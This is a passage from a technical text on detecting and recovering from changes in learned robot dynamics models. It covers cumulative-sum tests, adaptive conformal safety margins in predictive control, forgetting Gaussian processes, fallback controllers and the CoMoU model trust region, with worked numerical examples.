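Standardising the prediction error can also hide information. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Barak Or, 2026) tested monitors on 700 normal and 5,250 artificially disturbed sequences from a simulated pushing task. The plain error ranked a random disturbed sequence above a random normal one 98.2% of the time, compared with 97.2% for an error scaled by a measure of spread. The difference is small, and these monitors check proposed movements before a robot executes them, but the plain error is worth testing too.

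Running the complete test on long recordings of normal operation is therefore the best way to set the threshold. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same trade-off in systems with several learning agents. More sensitive settings detected a change earlier but raised many more alarms before the change and repeated alarms after it. Detection delays also varied widely between training runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that a detector is fast.

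### Changes that leave no trace

A change has no effect on the residuals if the policy never uses the part that changed. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) shows that no passive test can detect the change in this case. If a robot has lost power in the motor for turning left but only walks straight or turns right, its measurements are the same as they would be without the fault. The fault shows up only when the robot first needs to turn left, possibly to avoid a collision.

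Detecting such a fault in advance requires deliberate probing. *DARLING* (2026) forces probing actions at regular intervals, such as once every 100 rounds for a probing frequency of 0.01, and restarts learning when it detects a change. More frequent probing detects changes sooner but interrupts the task more often. On a physical robot, each probe must also be safe.

Some changes affect only one action. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, includes a case in which movements are rescaled only when the policy chooses a particular action. A detector that uses only states registers occasional odd movements, whereas one that also uses the action gets a consistent signal every time the policy chooses the affected action. Keeping separate cumulative sums for different actions, such as left and right turns, helps for the same reason, though more sums mean more false alarms.

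### Margins that widen after a miss

A planner can also respond gradually, without waiting for an alarm. *Adaptive conformal prediction* sets the planner's safety margin from its recent prediction errors and widens it whenever an error exceeds the margin. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

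where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. The margin is the error size that a fraction $1-\alpha_t$ of recent errors stayed below.

With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045 and each covered step raises it by 0.005. If recent errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the margin starts at 8.2 cm and grows to 9.6 cm after one miss and 12.9 cm after two in a row. A third consecutive miss makes $\alpha_t$ negative, and the margin is then infinite for the next seven steps. The margin also grows as large new errors enter the recent history.

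The guarantee needs no assumption about how the errors arise. After $T$ steps,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

In the example, the number of misses is always within 19 of the target number, so over 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, the miss rate is between 8.1% and 11.9%. With a step size of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, the margins vary less, but reaching the same precision takes about 9,500 steps.

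This guarantee is about an average, so it doesn't limit the risk at any particular step. Suppose a robot passes close to a wall on every tenth step, and its model is wrong only there. Margins that fail at the wall and hold everywhere else meet the 90% target exactly.

Enforcing the average too strictly can make individual margins worse. After 10,000 steps, a perfect predictor with a 10% chance of a miss at each step would typically be about 30 misses above or below the expected 1,000. The rule above allows a difference of at most 19, so to correct the count it sometimes has to make the margin too wide or too narrow. Gui, Barber and Ma prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) that this conflict begins when the permitted difference grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. Looser limits need not worsen the rate at which coverage errors accumulate on stable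 data. Gradually reducing the step size loosens the limit, but it also slows the response to a later change. Gibbs and Candès addressed short-term coverage in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), with bounds that don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance.

### Adaptive margins in predictive control

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses these margins in MPC for a drone avoiding a flying frisbee. The drone's dynamics are known and the frisbee's motion is uncertain, but the same method can use the residuals of a learned dynamics model.

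The planner needs a separate margin for each number of steps ahead. To update the margin for five steps ahead, it compares the frisbee's current position with the position predicted five steps ago. It then plans a path that stays at least the corresponding margin away from each predicted position. If the planner always finds such a path, the probability of avoiding a collision, averaged over all steps, is at least the target minus a term that shrinks with time.

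The conformal guarantee relies on infinite margins after repeated misses, but no path can satisfy an infinite margin. Dixit and colleagues therefore cap the margin at a physical limit on how far the obstacle can move. In simulations with a frisbee as the obstacle, the conformal planner found a feasible path only 81% to 84% of the time, compared with about 97% when a Kalman filter supplied the uncertainty. When the conformal planner found a path, it avoided the frisbee in at least 99.2% of cases, passing it at just over half to two-thirds of the distance produced by the Kalman filter's margins. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to find a path to overly large step sizes, and suggest adding a backup controller.

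*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the idea to a dynamics model that keeps learning during flight. The method measures the largest movement not accounted for by the model over the last planning horizon. It keeps one threshold for each step of the horizon and updates them in turn, because the outcome of a plan is known only after its horizon has passed. This gives a long-run guarantee for whole planning horizons instead of single steps, again provided that the planner always finds a safe action.

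To convert an accumulated error $q$ into a limit on the disturbance at each instant, the method assumes that the disturbance changes at a rate of at most $L_d$. It needs this assumption because a brief, strong gust can have the same total effect as a long, weak one. For small $q$, the limit is $\sqrt{2L_d q}$. With an unexplained velocity change of 0.1 m/s over half a second, the limit is 0.45 m/s² if $L_d$ is 1 m/s³ and 0.89 m/s² if $L_d$ is 4 m/s³. A load that drops off a drone changes the force almost instantly, so $L_d$ would have to be very large to cover that case. The simulated wind in the experiment also includes Gaussian noise, whose rate of change has no upper bound if the simulator draws a new value at each step.

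In that experiment, a simulated quadcopter flew between obstacles in changing wind with a target coverage of 90%. The true disturbance stayed within the predicted limit 98.77% of the time, and the quadcopter got through. With a disturbance observer, a standard way of estimating unmodelled forces, coverage was only 50%, and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. With learning switched off, coverage was 94.0%, but the margins were too wide for the quadcopter to fit through the gap. Recovery therefore needed both a better model and margins that reliably covered the true disturbance. The flight lasted five seconds, so each of the ten thresholds was updated about nine times, which is too few to test a long-run guarantee.

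### Gaussian processes that forget

The model itself can also allow for change. A *time-varying Gaussian process* treats time as an additional input, so that old readings gradually lose influence. One simple choice multiplies the usual kernel by a factor that decays with age:

$$k\big((z,t),(z',t')\big) = k(z,z')\,e^{-|t-t'|/\tau}.$$

The function's value at a given input has a correlation of about 0.9 with its value a minute earlier if $\tau$ is ten minutes, and 0.999 if $\tau$ is 17 hours.

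The earlier example had 20 old readings of 1.0 and five new readings of 0.5, taken after the true value fell to 0.5. The table shows how forgetting changes the result if the old readings were all taken a minute ago.

| Correlation over one minute | Standard deviation before new readings | Prediction after five new readings | Standard deviation afterwards | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
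| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.022 | 0.90 | 0.020 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 0.050 | 0.72 | 0.033 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.1 |

With fast forgetting, five readings are enough to correct the model. But after a minute without new readings, the standard deviation would be 0.44 even if nothing had changed, so a planner would become much more cautious wherever the robot had not been recently.

Choosing a decay time means assuming how fast the system changes. A correlation of 0.9 over one minute allows for typical changes of 0.45 in that time, so a drop of 0.5 is close to normal. A correlation of 0.999 allows for only 0.045, so after the same drop the model's predictions are wrong and its uncertainty is too small. A safety proof needs a firm limit on the change rather than a typical size. If a cart's slip at any given input can change by at most 1 cm per minute, a reading that is three minutes old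 requires an extra margin of 3 cm. Forgetting therefore suits gradual wear, which Scampicchio and colleagues mention as a reason for updating models online. A sudden change requires a separate test that can trigger the immediate removal of old data.

Maiworm and colleagues use a simpler form of forgetting in MPC. Their controller adds a new measurement to the Gaussian process if either the prediction error or the variance exceeds a threshold. When the dataset is full, it deletes the oldest point. If the system's behavior changes at familiar inputs, only the error criterion is likely to add new data. Deleting by age also removes data from regions the system has left, so the controller has to relearn them when the system returns.

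To keep their stability proof valid, Maiworm and colleagues accept an updated dataset only if it doesn't raise the planner's predicted cost. This rule could block the most important updates. If a robot picks up a heavy load, a correct model will often predict a higher cost than the old one, so the controller would keep the old model. The proof still limits the effect of the model's error, but that effect grows with the error.

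### A fallback that works after the change

An alarm is useful only if the backup controller works on the changed system. The earlier cart's backup did not work after the gearing changed. If the cart moves $g$ times the commanded distance, a backup that commands $-cx$ from position $x$ takes it to $(1-gc)x$, which is closer to the origin only if $gc$ is between 0 and 2. With the original $c$ of 1.2, the backup fails once $g$ exceeds 1.67. With a $c$ of 0.5, it works for any positive $g$ below 4, but each step only halves the distance to the origin on the unchanged cart.

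A fallback should be checked against the whole range of plausible changes, and simple, gentle controllers often tolerate the widest range. It also has to work from wherever the machine is when the alarm sounds. A test with one false alarm an hour has a delay of 22 time steps (0.44 s), during which a robot walking at 1 m/s covers 44 cm. The safe region has to leave room for that distance and for the distance the robot needs to stop. A drone may not be able to stop, so it needs a safe way to land instead.

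### Collecting new data safely

The next task is to decide which data still apply. A rough estimate of when the change happened is the step after the cumulative sum was last at zero. In the textbook example, this estimate is the second reading, but the change came after the seventh, so the new dataset would include six readings from before the change. Leaving out the readings around the estimated step reduces the number of old readings in the new dataset.

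Some of the old data can remain useful after a change. A heavier battery changes how a robot accelerates but not the geometry of its legs, so a small correction to the old model may be enough. The new data must contain information about what changed, and a cautious fallback may provide very little of it. For example, if the cart's position sensor has an error of 1 cm, a single 10 cm command determines the gearing factor to within about 0.1, a 1 cm command determines it only to within about 1, and keeping the cart still gives no information about it.

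The remedy is for the controller to make deliberate movements that are safe under every plausible change. If the gearing factor is below 4, a 10 cm command from the origin moves the cart less than 40 cm, which keeps it inside its 50 cm safe region. Averaging 16 such movements reduces the error in the estimated gearing factor to about 0.025. The controller can attempt larger movements as the range of plausible models shrinks.

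### CoMoU: a trust region on the model

A model fitted to a few new measurements can change abruptly and mislead the policy. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CoMoU*, address this in *offline-to-online* learning, where training starts from a log and continues with new trials. CoMoU puts the trust region on the dynamics model instead of the policy. It fits the new model to the collected data, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the old model to the new one. The solution is a weighted average:

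$$p_{t+1}(s'\mid s,a) = (1-w)\,p_t(s'\mid s,a) + w\,\rho_t(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $p_t$ is the old model, $\rho_t$ gives the frequencies in the data and $w$ is between 0 and 1. Since the new model keeps at least a share $1-w$ of every old probability, the divergence can never exceed $-\log(1-w)$. With a $w$ of 0.1, that is 0.105.

Suppose a robot's model predicts a 1% chance of slipping, and wet weather raises the true chance to 5%. With $w = 0.1$ and data that reflect the new rate, the prediction rises to 1.4% after one update and 3.6% after ten. The constraint limits the effect of a few misleading measurements, but it also delays a needed correction.

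*CoMoU* proves that the model converges to the true dynamics if the frequencies in the data do. After the environment changes, that condition fails if old data remain in the mixture. For example, if the slip rate rises from 1% to 5% and the data contain a million old transitions and 5,000 new ones, the combined slip rate is 1.02%, and the model would converge to that instead of 5%. The trust region adds no lasting bias, but it can't remove the bias from old data.

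The other theorem limits how much the real return can change when one model's optimal policy replaces the previous model's. The limit has a term

$$\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,(r_{\max}+V_{\max})\,H,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the KL limit, $V_{\max}$ the largest value and $H$ the episode length, plus terms for the errors of both models. With a largest reward of 1, a largest value of 100 and 1,000-step episodes, keeping the first term below 10 points would require an $\epsilon$ of about $5\times10^{-9}$. The error terms also stay large for as long as both models are wrong about the changed system. Chen and colleagues say that the theorem ensures the avoidance of performance collapse, but at practical step sizes the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

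They started from policies and models trained with MOPO on 12 D4RL datasets and continued training for about 110,000 steps. Averaged over three runs, CoMoU generally learned faster than four earlier offline-to-online methods, without a loss in final performance. On Walker2d, fine-tuning the same models without the constraint caused performance to collapse, and CoMoU also learned faster than MBPO trained from scratch. Most values of $w$ worked well on HalfCheetah. These tests show that the constraint helps when a policy moves into new states. They all kept the original dynamics, so they don't show how well it handles changes such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor.

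### Returning to normal operation

Before the normal controller resumes, the updated model should predict new trajectories within its stated uncertainty, including movements like those the controller will make. The error threshold and safety margins also need recalculating, because they depend on the old model's residuals.

The riskiest period is immediately after the switch, because the repair may not have worked. Starting both sums in the cumulative-sum test at half the threshold instead of zero makes the test more sensitive during this period. With a threshold of 5, this *head start* cuts the average time to detect a remaining shift of one standard deviation from 10.38 steps to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 steps to 430. If the model is correct, the sums soon drift back to zero and the test returns to its normal sensitivity.
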